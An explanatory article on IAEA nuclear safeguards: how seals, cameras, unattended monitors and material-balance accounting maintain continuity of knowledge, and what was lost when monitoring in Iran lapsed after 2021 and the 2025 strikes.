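# Continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards and what is lost when monitoring lapses

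## What nuclear safeguards verify and what continuity of knowledge means

Nuclear safeguards are the measurements, records and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors measure the uranium or plutonium at a facility and compare the result with the operator's records. Between inspections, they depend on seals, cameras and unattended instruments for assurance that nobody has moved, altered or replaced the material they measured. Specialists call this unbroken assurance continuity of knowledge.

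Much of the recent public argument about the term "continuity of knowledge" concerns Iran. Iran cut back monitoring in 2021 and 2022, and the military strikes of June 2025 left inspectors unable to verify its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent uranium-235 (natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent). Each time, governments wanted to know how far they could still rely on the earlier measurements.

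### Three layers of commitment

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, empowers it to apply safeguards but does not by itself oblige any state to accept them. For most countries the obligation comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA verification. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) says this agreement gives the Agency both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The purpose is to detect diversion, which the glossary defines as removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, missing uranium is a safeguards matter even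 if the Agency has found no weapon or plan for one.

Under such an agreement, inspectors may examine records, measure any of the material themselves, check the operator's instruments, and use seals and cameras. The treaty commitment is binding, so they can seal a declared uranium cylinder without a separate deal.

The additional protocol is a separate legal instrument that a state may choose to conclude. The Agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. The protocol widens what the state must declare to include uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They use this access selectively, as the model text bars the Agency from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

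Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, it agreed to apply the protocol provisionally and to accept monitoring that went beyond both the protocol and its safeguards agreement. That included surveillance of the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

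The legal consequences of switching off a camera depend on which layer it belonged to. A centrifuge rotor contains no uranium when it leaves the workshop, so an agreement about nuclear material gives the Agency no obvious right to film rotors being made around the clock. Iran could therefore switch off a workshop camera and still argue that it was honouring its safeguards agreement, but it could not argue this after breaking the seal on a container of enriched uranium.

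### Keeping the books

Nuclear material accountancy resembles stocktaking in a warehouse, but uses laboratory measurements. The operator divides its plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure every transfer in or out. It records those transfers and periodically takes a physical inventory by measuring the material present. The state sends the figures to the Agency and must report inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Inspectors then audit the records and take their own measurements.

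Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a facility's records and the amount found in a physical inventory. For countable objects, such as fuel assemblies in a store, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A plant that handles gas, powder or liquid will almost always have some MUF, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes.

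### How much, and how fast

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a threshold called a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It allows for processing losses and, according to the IAEA glossary, should not be confused with a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235), a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains that amount.

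The Agency accounts for speed through conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate pessimistically assumes that all the necessary facilities exist, the state has already tested its processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the conversion plant and to assemble the device.

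Under the Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules the Agency developed between 1988 and 1995, conversion time determines how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. Direct-use material is material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment. The customary timeliness goals are one month for direct-use material that has not been in a reactor, three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel, and one year for everything else.

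| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or HEU in compounds, mixtures or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural, 20 t depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

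The goals are loose. Someone who took HEU metal the day after a monthly inspection would have nearly a month before the next one, and the estimated conversion time is only seven to ten days. The goals are also less uniform than they used to be. The IAEA glossary's entry on inspection frequency still ties visits to "timeliness detection goals" but gives no numbers for them, and the Agency now writes a separate approach for each state, with its own detection targets. The three figures are best treated as a customary benchmark.

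### Why inspectors do not simply measure everything again

Even on the day of an inspection they measure only a sample. The IAEA glossary gives the basic formula for its size:

$$n = N\,(1-\beta^{1/D})$$

Here $N$ is the number of containers, $\beta$ is the highest probability of missing a diversion that inspectors will accept, and $D$ is the number of containers someone would have to empty to collect the amount of concern. In a store of 100 containers with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, diverting one significant quantity means emptying five. To have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty container, inspectors must check 37. A 50 percent chance requires checking 13, and a 20 percent chance requires five. The formula does not account for measurement error, so real plans combine quick checks on many items with precise ones on a few.

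Precise measurement is slow. It involves weighing the container, drawing a representative sample, shipping it to the Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, and usually dissolving it in acid. Some material is also inaccessible for long periods. Some power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, and nobody can measure the fuel while the core is closed. In a year without refuelling, inspectors accept the core's contents based on an unbroken seal and the operator's loading records, then check the fuel when the core is next opened.

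The model for comprehensive safeguards agreements also limits the Agency's routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and it caps the person-days that inspectors may spend at each facility. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the yearly cap is $30\sqrt{L}$ person-days or 450, whichever is greater, where $L$ is the plant's largest inventory or yearly throughput in "effective kilograms" (for enriched uranium, weight times the square of the enrichment). A plant holding 400 kg of uranium at 60 percent has 144 effective kilograms, for which the formula gives 360 person-days. Its cap is therefore 450, enough to have an inspector present every day of the year.

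If the same 400 kg is in a sealed store, the inspection cap falls to 50 person-days a year. Spread over monthly visits, that is about four person-days each time, which is probably enough to check seals, review camera recordings and remeasure a few containers, but hardly enough to re-establish the inventory from scratch. The model agreement's lower cap in effect depends on the seal. The agreement also uses the phrase "continuity of knowledge" in providing that inspections should be no more intensive than necessary but sufficient to maintain it for the flow and inventory of nuclear material.

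### The inference

Suppose inspectors measure twenty cylinders of uranium on 1 March, seal them, and leave a camera running. On 1 April the seals are intact and the recording shows nobody near the cylinders. The inspectors conclude, without measuring the uranium again, that the cylinders hold what they held a month before. This conclusion rests on the March measurement and a record with no sign of access since.

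Finding no sign of access is evidence that none occurred only if access would have left a sign. A camera pointing at the wrong door would record no sign of access even if someone had entered. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson find that every version of safeguards since the 1960s has rested on the same hypothesis: a state that breaks its obligations will produce indications that inspectors should be able to detect, so if they detect none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. They add that the credibility of this conclusion depends on how effective the verification measures are.

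The inference carries forward any error in the original measurement, so a cylinder that inspectors misjudged in March is still misjudged in April, however good the seal. An intact chain supports the old figure, but a broken one does not establish that anything is missing. According to the IAEA glossary, an anomaly in seals or surveillance does not necessarily mean that someone has removed material, and the final resolution comes from verifying the material itself.

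### Correctness and completeness

All this concerns material that the state has declared. A declaration is correct if it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. Seals are of little help in checking completeness, since nobody can seal a container they do not know exists.

Until the early 1990s, safeguards dealt almost entirely with correctness. Bytchkov and Carlson recount that this changed in 1991 with the discovery that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement in force, had built a clandestine weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The Agency responded with Programme 93+2, a package of reforms that began in 1993 and led to the additional protocol. The Agency arguably already had the authority to look for undeclared material, since a comprehensive agreement covers all the material that falls under it, declared or not, but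 it had limited means to do so. Today, in a state with a comprehensive agreement, the Agency aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

The Agency verifies correctness mostly by measuring quantities of material, with margins of error. To assess completeness, it draws on satellite images, trade records, traces of uranium on swabs and the wider access the protocol allows, and judges whether all the evidence is consistent. For a state with both instruments in force, the Agency may eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999.

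Continuity of knowledge mainly helps verify correctness, but the workshop cameras in Iran show that it can also help verify completeness. If inspectors have tracked every centrifuge since it left the factory, they can put a limit on how many machines a hidden plant could contain. If they lose track, they can no longer set that limit, even if every declared gram of uranium is still in place.

### A narrow use of the term and a wider one

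The IAEA glossary has no separate entry for continuity of knowledge in its chapter on containment and surveillance, so the meaning has to come from the neighbouring definitions. Containment consists of the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that preserve continuity of knowledge by preventing "undetected access" to the contents or undetected movement of them. A wall or lid that someone can break still qualifies, provided the break shows. Surveillance is the collection of information, through inspectors' observation or recording devices, to maintain continuity of knowledge of nuclear material, the containment, the Agency's equipment and activities on the site. A seal is a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a containment. Before inspectors can say that a seal has preserved continuity of knowledge of the "identity and integrity" of the material,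 they must examine the container, the means of attachment and the seal itself.

The definitions differ in what the knowledge is about, whether items, site activities or the identity of a particular batch, but their logic is much the same. A seal either shows tampering or does not, and when planning inspections the Agency often assumes that checking seals is error-free. *Containment and surveillance* (1997), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a United States nuclear weapons laboratory, uses "continuity of knowledge" in the same restricted way, for technical means that cover the intervals between inspections.

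In 2014, researchers at Sandia, Purdue University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed a broader use of the term "continuity of knowledge" in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*. They applied it to all the data streams the Agency uses to reach a conclusion about a state, and they treated confidence as a matter of degree. In their account, confidence depends on factors such as the time since the measurement, the surveillance of attributes, the authentication of the information, what is known about past system failures, and the number and type of data collections.

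The yes-or-no test leaves out elapsed time. On a strict reading, a seal intact after five years is as good as one intact after a week, but few inspectors would trust both equally, because a longer interval gives equipment more time to fail and an adversary more time to find a way round it. In practice, the Agency already allows for degrees of confidence. Where material is hard to remeasure, it normally applies two independent measures at once, such as a seal and a camera.

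The wider sense has a drawback, though. If continuity comes in degrees, a state whose cameras have been off for six months can say that satellite images and its own records preserve part of it, and the argument becomes about how much. Under the narrow sense, that state has broken continuity, and the inspectors need to go back and measure.

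## How seals, cameras and unattended monitors keep a measurement valid

Inspectors are away most of the time, and whether they have to measure again depends on what their equipment recorded while they were gone. In 2024 the IAEA had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and its inspectors spent 14,777 days in the field. That averages fewer than eleven days per location, though large plants get far more and small laboratories far less.

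### One container between two visits

A steel container might, for example, hold 8.3 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which 5 kg is uranium-235. Inspectors weigh the container, subtract its empty weight and the weight of anything chemically bound to the uranium, and measure the enrichment through the wall with a hand-held gamma-ray detector. They may also take a small sample for the laboratory at Seibersdorf.

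The container stays with the operator while the laboratory analyzes the sample, so inspectors seal the container. If the seal is intact when the result arrives, they can apply the result to the container because nobody has opened it since the sample left.

Inspectors attach the seal by threading a wire through the container's lid and body so that the lid cannot open while the wire is intact. They join the ends of the wire inside the seal, then record the seal's number and position. The Agency calls the container, wire and seal together a sealing system.

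At the next inspection, inspectors have to examine the seal, the wire and the drum. Even an intact seal leaves the contents in doubt if the drum is corroded or dented, or if an inspector threaded the wire too loosely the first time. If all three are sound and the seal is the one they left, the inspectors carry the earlier figure of 5 kg forward to the new date.

Some enclosures are hard to examine. A storage cask for spent fuel can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so lifting it every year to check its underside is impractical. Inspectors can instead run a second seal between the cask and something immovable. If this seal is intact, the cask has not moved, and they don't need to examine its base.

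Seals have uses besides protecting a finished measurement. During a stocktake that lasts several days, they keep the containers that inspectors have already checked apart from the rest, so nobody counts the same item twice. Inspectors also seal material they have not yet measured, to keep it unchanged until they can. In that case, the seal shows only that the contents have not changed since it was applied. The Agency also seals its own cameras and instrument cabinets.

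### Passive and active seals

A passive seal has no electronics. *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the IAEA's magazine, *IAEA Bulletin*, describes the type inspectors have used since the 1960s, a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. A double copper cap snaps onto a base with the ends of the wire inside, and both pieces have unique markings on their inner surfaces. To check the seal, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the pieces to Vienna, where staff verify the markings.

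The weakness of this procedure is that the inspector has to put on a new seal and leave the plant before anyone in Vienna confirms that the old one was genuine. If it was not, the Agency has to send people back.

The field verifiable passive seal, the replacement for the metal capsule, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. When attaching one, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a dedicated reader and sends them to headquarters. On the next visit the inspector photographs the seal again, and software compares the two sets on the spot. The Agency planned to widen the seal's use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal capsule.

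An active seal contains a battery and a circuit that continuously monitors a loop, usually a fibre-optic cable. It logs every opening and closing, protects the log cryptographically, and can be reused. Active seals are most useful where the operator has legitimate reasons to open the enclosure, because a passive seal must be replaced after each opening. The operator can open an actively sealed store for planned work, and inspectors later compare the log with the work the operator declared.

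| Type | How inspectors check it | When they have the result | What they learn about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal capsule (passive) | Cut it off, compare inner markings in Vienna | After the return to headquarters | Only that it was opened at some point since the last visit |
| Field verifiable (passive) | Photograph it, compare with reference photographs | During the inspection | The same |
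| Active | Read the electronic log on site or remotely | During the inspection, or sooner if it transmits | When each opening and closing happened |

A passive seal doesn't record when it was opened, so if inspectors find one broken after a month, they have to account for all 30 days. An active seal records the time. If it logged an opening at 02:10 on the twelfth, inspectors can go straight to the camera pictures for that night. However, an active seal needs a working battery and has more parts that can fail.

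Most seals are still the simple, passive kind, which made up more than 17,000 of the about 27,900 seals that inspectors verified in 2021, according to the IAEA Bulletin. The total fell to about 25,800 in 2024, by the IAEA's count, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives more than 24,000 for 2025.

Seals can be defeated, so the Agency evaluates the vulnerability of its equipment, sometimes with outside experts, before authorising it for use.

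### Cameras

Seals suit material that stays in place, but they are of little use in a hall where staff move containers every day or over an open pool of spent fuel, so the IAEA relies on cameras there. At the end of 2024 it had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities in 33 states and Taiwan, which means roughly one safeguarded location in six had a camera. It also shared 411 cameras belonging to state or regional authorities. Xinhua reported nearly 1,400 IAEA cameras for 2025.

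These cameras mostly take still pictures at a set interval, and many also take one when something in the view changes. The interval depends on the operation inspectors want to detect. Suppose it takes at least 20 minutes to bring a crane over, lift a container and carry it out of the room. A camera taking a picture every five minutes would photograph the operation at least four times. It would also produce 288 pictures a day and 8,640 in a 30-day month, almost all of them showing an empty room.

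Inspectors review these pictures with software that helps them find the frames where something changed, then compare those frames with the operator's account. If the operator declared that staff moved two containers on the morning of the twelfth, the pictures should show two containers moving that morning and none at any other time. An undeclared movement in the pictures needs an explanation, and so does a declared movement missing from them.

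Camera surveillance depends on the pictures being genuine. The camera sits for months in a building that belongs to the party under inspection, so the Agency requires two separate protections, authentication and encryption. Authentication gives assurance that the data came from that particular camera and that nobody has changed them since. Typically the equipment computes a short code from each picture and a secret key, and stores the code with the picture. If someone alters the picture without the key, the code no longer matches. Encryption scrambles the picture so that only inspectors and other authorised staff can read it. It mainly protects the state, since pictures from inside a nuclear plant can reveal commercial or security secrets.

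Authentication does not guarantee useful data, since inspectors learn nothing about the containers from a genuine picture of a dark room. It also depends on the parts that hold the key and do the computing, which the Agency calls security-critical components. If one of them is compromised, the Agency can no longer authenticate anything the device produces and may not use it to draw conclusions. A camera can therefore work perfectly and still produce pictures that are worthless for safeguards, because the Agency cannot rule out that somebody had access to its internal parts. When a state takes cameras down and later offers to put them back, as became an issue with Iran after 2022, this rule matters as much as the missing pictures.

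The Agency uses state-owned cameras only under a written arrangement that sets out the procedures, including any extra steps it needs to keep its conclusions independent of the state.

### Instruments that measure by themselves

Cameras record movement, but they cannot show what is flowing through a pipe. To monitor that, the IAEA uses unattended monitoring systems, which consist of radiation detectors and other sensors connected to a computer and power supply in a cabinet designed to reveal tampering. At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 180 of these systems at 64 facilities or regional offices.

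Unattended monitors are most useful where material moves too often for anyone to watch. Some power reactors refuel while running, so used fuel bundles leave the core all year round. A monitor close to the core detects the neutrons and gamma rays from each bundle as it comes out, and a second instrument counts the bundles by their gamma rays as they travel through guide tubes to the storage pool. If no bundle has gone missing, both counts match the operator's log.

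In research reactors, inspectors can check the power with a flow meter and two thermometers. The heat that the cooling water carries away equals its flow, times its heat capacity, times the rise in its temperature. If 100 kg of water passes each second and comes out 12 °C warmer, the reactor is producing about 5 megawatts:

$$100 \times 4.18 \times 12 \approx 5{,}000\ \text{kW}$$

A reactor that ran well above its declared power, or at times when the operator said it was shut down, could have been irradiating undeclared material to make plutonium. A continuous power record would show the undeclared operation, but an inspector who visits on a day when the reactor is running as declared would probably miss it.

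The online enrichment monitor does something similar for centrifuge plants. In these plants uranium flows through pipes as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and inspectors want to know its enrichment at every moment. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy, so a detector on the outside of the pipe can count them. The count alone is ambiguous, because it rises with enrichment and also with the amount of gas in the pipe. The monitor therefore measures the pressure and temperature of the gas too, which together give its density. In simplified form:

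$$E = K\,\frac{(R-B)\,T}{P}$$

Here $E$ is the enrichment, $R$ the count rate, $B$ the background (including rays from uranium stuck to the pipe wall), $T$ the absolute temperature, $P$ the pressure, and $K$ a calibration constant. If the net count rate doubles while pressure and temperature stay the same, the enrichment has doubled. If the pressure doubles too, there is twice as much gas at the same enrichment.

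Before unattended enrichment monitors were available, inspectors had to take gas samples and wait for laboratory results, so they knew the enrichment level only for the days they sampled. The IAEA installed one of these monitors at Iran's Natanz plant in 2016 under the JCPOA, and Iran removed it in 2022.

An enrichment monitor measures only the percentage of uranium-235 in the gas. To calculate the amount, inspectors also need to know how much gas has passed, which they can get from a flow meter or from scales under the cylinders that collect it. For example, a plant that produces 3 kg of uranium a day at 60 percent makes 1.8 kg of uranium-235 a day and reaches a significant quantity in about two weeks. With both readings, inspectors can follow that total and compare it with the operator's own weighings. If they have only one, they have to rely on the operator for the other.

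### Knowing that a device still works

An empty record can mean that nothing happened or that the device was not working. Safeguards equipment reports on its own condition to distinguish the two cases. The Agency calls this information state-of-health data, which includes any sign of a fault, a limit on the equipment's performance, or tampering.

How often the Agency receives these data matters as much as their content. Suppose inspectors visit a store of HEU every 30 days and its camera fails on the third day. If they learn of the failure only at the next visit, they have lost 27 days of pictures, which is almost the entire one-month timeliness goal for HEU. The IAEA (2026) reminded Iran of this goal after the 2025 strikes. If the camera sends a short status message every day, the Agency notices on the fourth day and can ask for access, send a technician or sometimes repair the fault remotely.

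### Sending the data out or keeping them on site

Equipment can send daily health messages only if it has an outside connection. If the state agrees, the same connection can also carry the pictures and measurements. At the end of 2024 the IAEA was collecting 1,927 streams of unattended data remotely from 167 facilities in 32 countries and Taiwan, up from 165 facilities a year earlier. At other sites the data stay in the equipment until an inspector collects them. Systems that transmit data also keep a backup copy on site.

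Remote transmission of monitoring data reduces inspectors' travel. The IAEA gives the example of refuelling a light water reactor, which can take weeks. Cameras and detectors record the whole operation, so inspectors need not be present. Remote transmission also helps when material will soon become hard to check, as when an operator loads spent fuel into a canister and welds it shut, which makes verifying the contents very hard. For such steps, the IAEA has systems that compare the operator's declared events with the instruments' data in near real time. Once the two match and the data are complete, the system notifies the operator, who can go ahead with the weld.

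Remote transmission and on-site storage differ most when equipment is destroyed or inspectors are shut out. If inspectors last collected data on 1 June and a fire destroys the equipment on 20 June, the Agency already has the record up to the fire if the data were transmitted remotely, but nothing after 1 June if they were stored on site. The Agency also can't get the stored data if the state shuts inspectors out, although the record may still exist and the state decides whether anyone sees it. From early 2021 Iran let some cameras run on those terms.

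A state can also cut a transmission line, but the Agency would notice within a day or so and would keep everything that had arrived before the cut. Some states are still reluctant to allow remote transmission, mostly because they do not want a continuous stream of pictures from sensitive plants leaving the country. Encryption does not fully address that worry, because the Agency itself can read the pictures.

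### When a device reports an anomaly

A broken wire, a seal number that does not match the list, a gap in the camera images and a radiation reading that matches no declared movement are all anomalies. Most have ordinary explanations, such as a forklift that caught the wire or a lamp that burned out. Inspectors verified 25,800 seals in 2024. If accidents damaged one seal in 200, an invented figure, about 130 of those would have been damaged by accident. Even if one more had been broken to hide a theft, inspectors who treated every broken seal as a diversion would nearly always be wrong. But if they dismissed every broken seal, a thief could pass off a deliberate break as an accident.

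The Agency deals with this first by asking for prompt notice. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, it must hear by the fastest means available if anyone has compromised a seal or camera or may have to, for example because a fire crew had to cut into a store. Some arrangements let the operator remove a particular seal after giving advance notice. Same-day notice shortens the period in doubt and makes an innocent explanation easier to check.

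Inspectors then look for other evidence. They can compare crane logs and work orders with pictures from neighbouring cameras and the times recorded in an active seal's log. The comparison may make an explanation very likely, but inspectors still have to measure the material to be sure.

Inspectors weigh the container of 5 kg again, measure its enrichment again and perhaps take another sample. They need both measurements because the records give the quantity of uranium and its enrichment. If both agree with the records within measurement error, the declared uranium is there. The inspectors then put on a new seal, and continuity of knowledge starts again from that day. If they find less than the records show, they have evidence that material is missing.

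The same order of work applies on a much larger scale in Iran. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, said inspectors on any visit there should first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. If the seals are intact, much of the measuring may be unnecessary, but if they are broken, inspectors will have to find and measure the uranium to determine whether any is missing.

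### Two measures at once

The Agency calls a seal and a camera dual measures when it uses them together on material that is hard to remeasure, such as spent fuel in a closed cask. If the camera fails but the seal is intact, inspectors still have one unbroken record and may not have to open the cask.

The gain is easy to calculate under a generous assumption. As an illustration, suppose that a seal and a camera each fail to register access 5 percent of the time, and that the failures have nothing to do with each other. Then both fail together in

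$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25 percent of cases. One missed access in 20 becomes one in 400.

The assumption that the failures are unrelated is doing most of the work. A power cut can stop two cameras on the same circuit, or a camera and a radiation monitor, and an explosion can destroy everything in the room. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose that in 1 percent of cases some single event disables both devices, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of having no record is now

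$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0125$$

which is about 1.25 percent, five times the earlier figure. Better devices hardly help. If each device missed access only 1 percent of the time instead of 5, the combined figure would fall only to about 1.01 percent, because the shared event accounts for nearly all of it.

When two devices are used together, it matters more that they fail for different reasons than that each one is excellent. Two cameras on one power supply are a poor pair because a single power failure can stop both. A camera and a passive seal are a better pair because the seal needs no electricity. Batteries help keep cameras running through short power cuts, and remote transmission helps preserve what they recorded before an explosion.

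Dual measures also produce more false alarms. If each device gives a false alarm in 1 percent of inspection periods, a pair will give at least one in about 2 percent, and someone has to investigate each alarm.

No choice of equipment protects against losing access to the site. Without access, inspectors cannot check a passive seal or retrieve pictures from a camera that stores them on site. A state that denies access therefore disables both measures at once, even if their electronics are independent, and the 0.25 percent figure no longer applies.

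## What a gap in monitoring destroys and what can still be measured

Inspectors can start weighing cylinders the same day a state readmits them. Uranium in a closed cylinder stays as it was, so a year's lapse has little effect on that measurement. But the inspectors cannot go back to watch a truck leave or count the parts a workshop made during the lapse.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which Grossi sent to the Board of Governors in September of that year, reflects this difference. He wrote that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, which "urgently needs to be addressed". He wrote that it had also lost, and "will not be able to restore", continuity of knowledge of centrifuges and their parts, heavy water (which some reactors need) and yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that mills make from ore.

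### Four kinds of knowledge

What inspectors want to know about a nuclear programme falls into four kinds, which survive a gap very unequally.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What is left after a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks that still exist | Uranium in a store | The material itself, which inspectors can measure again |
| Flows in and out | Uranium that a plant produced or shipped | Only the net effect on the stock |
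| Equipment made | Centrifuge rotors | Whatever machines inspectors later see |
| Past operation | How long a reactor ran, and at what power | Indirect traces, which seldom fix an amount |

Inspectors can weigh a drum of yellowcake today, but its weight doesn't show how many other drums the mill filled. This is probably why Grossi included the "current inventory" of yellowcake among the things the Agency cannot restore. Iran has not let the Agency monitor its yellowcake since February 2021, so inspectors could count the drums Iran showed them but would have no figure to compare the count with.

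### The material balance

To see why flows matter so much, it helps to work through the equation that inspectors use to test a plant's books between two stocktakings:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{beginning inventory} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{ending inventory}$$

Suppose a plant begins the year with 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It produces another 60 kg and ships 20 kg, so the books should stand at 440 kg. At the next stocktaking the staff find 438 kg:

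$$400 + 60 - 20 - 438 = 2\ \text{kg}$$

Whether 2 kg matters depends on how well the plant can measure. The IAEA glossary lists 0.2 percent (one standard deviation) as the uncertainty an enrichment plant should achieve when it closes a balance, which is about 0.9 kg on 440 kg. A difference of 2 kg is a little over two standard deviations, and measurement error alone would produce one that large, in either direction, about once in 40 balances. Inspectors would ask about it, probably starting with the pipes, because operators mostly estimate the uranium left in the equipment from models, which are less accurate than scales. The missing 2 kg contains only 1.2 kg of uranium-235, about a twentieth of a significant quantity.

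The same 2 kg would be well within the expected uncertainty for a scrap store, which is 4 percent, or nearly 18 kg. For plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, the expected uncertainty is 1 percent, so a plant with 800 kg of plutonium in its balance has an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. These values date from the 1970s, and a modern plant may have a lower uncertainty. Still, an operator at a large plant could take a little plutonium at a time and pass off the loss as measurement error. The Agency lists this as a known method of concealment, called "diversion into MUF".

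Real balances are untidier than the textbook kind. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, drew one up for Iran's uranium enriched to just under 5 percent, using the Agency's published figures for the summer of 2021. Iran began with 1,773.2 kg, produced 505 kg at its main plant at Natanz and 62.6 kg at a pilot plant, and fed 589.1 kg into centrifuges to enrich it further:

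$$1773.2 + 505 + 62.6 - 589.1 = 1751.7\ \text{kg}$$

The Agency reported 1,774.8 kg, which is 23.1 kg more than the sum. MUF is therefore negative, an apparent gain of about 1.3 percent. Part of the difference may arise because the Natanz production figure stops on 27 August, while the Agency's stock estimate is for 30 August. Three more days at that summer's rate would have added about 16 kg, less whatever Iran used as feed in that time. At 5 percent enrichment, 23 kg of uranium contains little more than 1 kg of uranium-235, while a significant quantity of this kind of material contains 75 kg. The balance is close enough to be useful because inspectors were still verifying what came out of the centrifuges.

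### Two histories with the same total

Now suppose nobody records the additions and removals. Inspectors leave 440 kg of uranium at 60 percent in a store beside a working enrichment plant, lose access for a year, and measure 440 kg when they return. Both of these histories fit:

$$440 + 0 - 0 - 440 = 0$$

$$440 + 50 - 50 - 440 = 0$$

The plant may have stood idle, or it may have made 50 kg while somebody took 50 kg away. That 50 kg would contain 30 kg of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity. Better scales could not distinguish these histories, because both leave the same amount of material in the store. Inspectors know only the starting and final amounts, which give the difference between additions and removals but not the size of either. If they had found 430 kg, they could say that at least 10 kg had left, but they could not rule out that more had.

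Someone can still fill in the equation with the operator's figures and call the result MUF, but it will then mostly measure whether the operator's books agree with themselves. Estimating the flows from outside gives a more honest answer and a much vaguer one. If inspectors can estimate the year's production only to within 10 kg (one standard deviation), the uncertainty of the whole balance becomes

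$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 10^2} \approx 10\ \text{kg}$$

and the accuracy of the two stocktakings, which took days of careful work, hardly affects it.

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to establish independently that one of the flows was zero, which inspectors may be able to do if, for example, the plant had no electricity all year. If nothing was added, a recount alone reveals any removal. But the gap in monitoring also covers whether the plant was idle.

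The other way is to look at neighbouring accounts, because enriched uranium has to come from somewhere. To make 50 kg at 60 percent from uranium at 5 percent, leaving waste at 1 percent, a plant needs

$$50 \times \frac{60-1}{5-1} \approx 740\ \text{kg}$$

of feed. The waste figure is realistic: Albright and colleagues put the average for one production line at Iran's pilot plant at about 1 percent. If inspectors kept an unbroken record of the 5 percent stock, they would notice 740 kg leaving it, along with some 690 kg of new waste. One good account can in this way repair a hole in the account next to it.

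The repair fails if the operator had undeclared feed. Starting from natural uranium and leaving waste at 0.3 percent, the same 50 kg would take more than 7 tonnes, which would be hard to hide if inspectors had tracked the yellowcake since it left the mill. But nobody outside Iran has tracked the country's yellowcake since February 2021. The accounts that could settle how much enriched uranium Iran made therefore depend on a yellowcake record that the Agency says it cannot restore.

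### What past operation leaves behind

Some past events leave a good physical record. The radioactivity of used reactor fuel falls at a known rate, so anyone who measured it once can calculate what it should be later. The IAEA last visited the Tehran Research Reactor on 18 May 2025, and in September it could still calculate that all but two pieces of that reactor's irradiated fuel in Iran gave off at least 1 rem an hour at one metre, a dose strong enough to make the fuel awkward to handle. The calculation holds for a gap of any length, provided that nobody has put the fuel back in a reactor or chemically processed it.

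Enrichment leaves no comparable record of how long a plant ran. A centrifuge that has spun for six months looks much like one that has spun for nine, and traces of uranium on a wall can show how enriched the gas was but not how many kilograms passed through. Inspectors usually extrapolate by multiplying the last production rate they verified by the number of days in the gap, assuming that the plant kept running as before.

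Data from the summer of 2021 can be used to test this kind of extrapolation, because the Agency verified production in two successive quarters and Albright and colleagues published the rates. At Natanz, Iran had been making 2.4 kg a day of uranium enriched up to 5 percent. If inspectors had then been locked out and had assumed the same rate for the next 96 days, they would have estimated 230 kg, but Iran made 505 kg. It had brought more centrifuges back into use after an explosion in April and had started to feed some of them with slightly enriched uranium instead of natural uranium.

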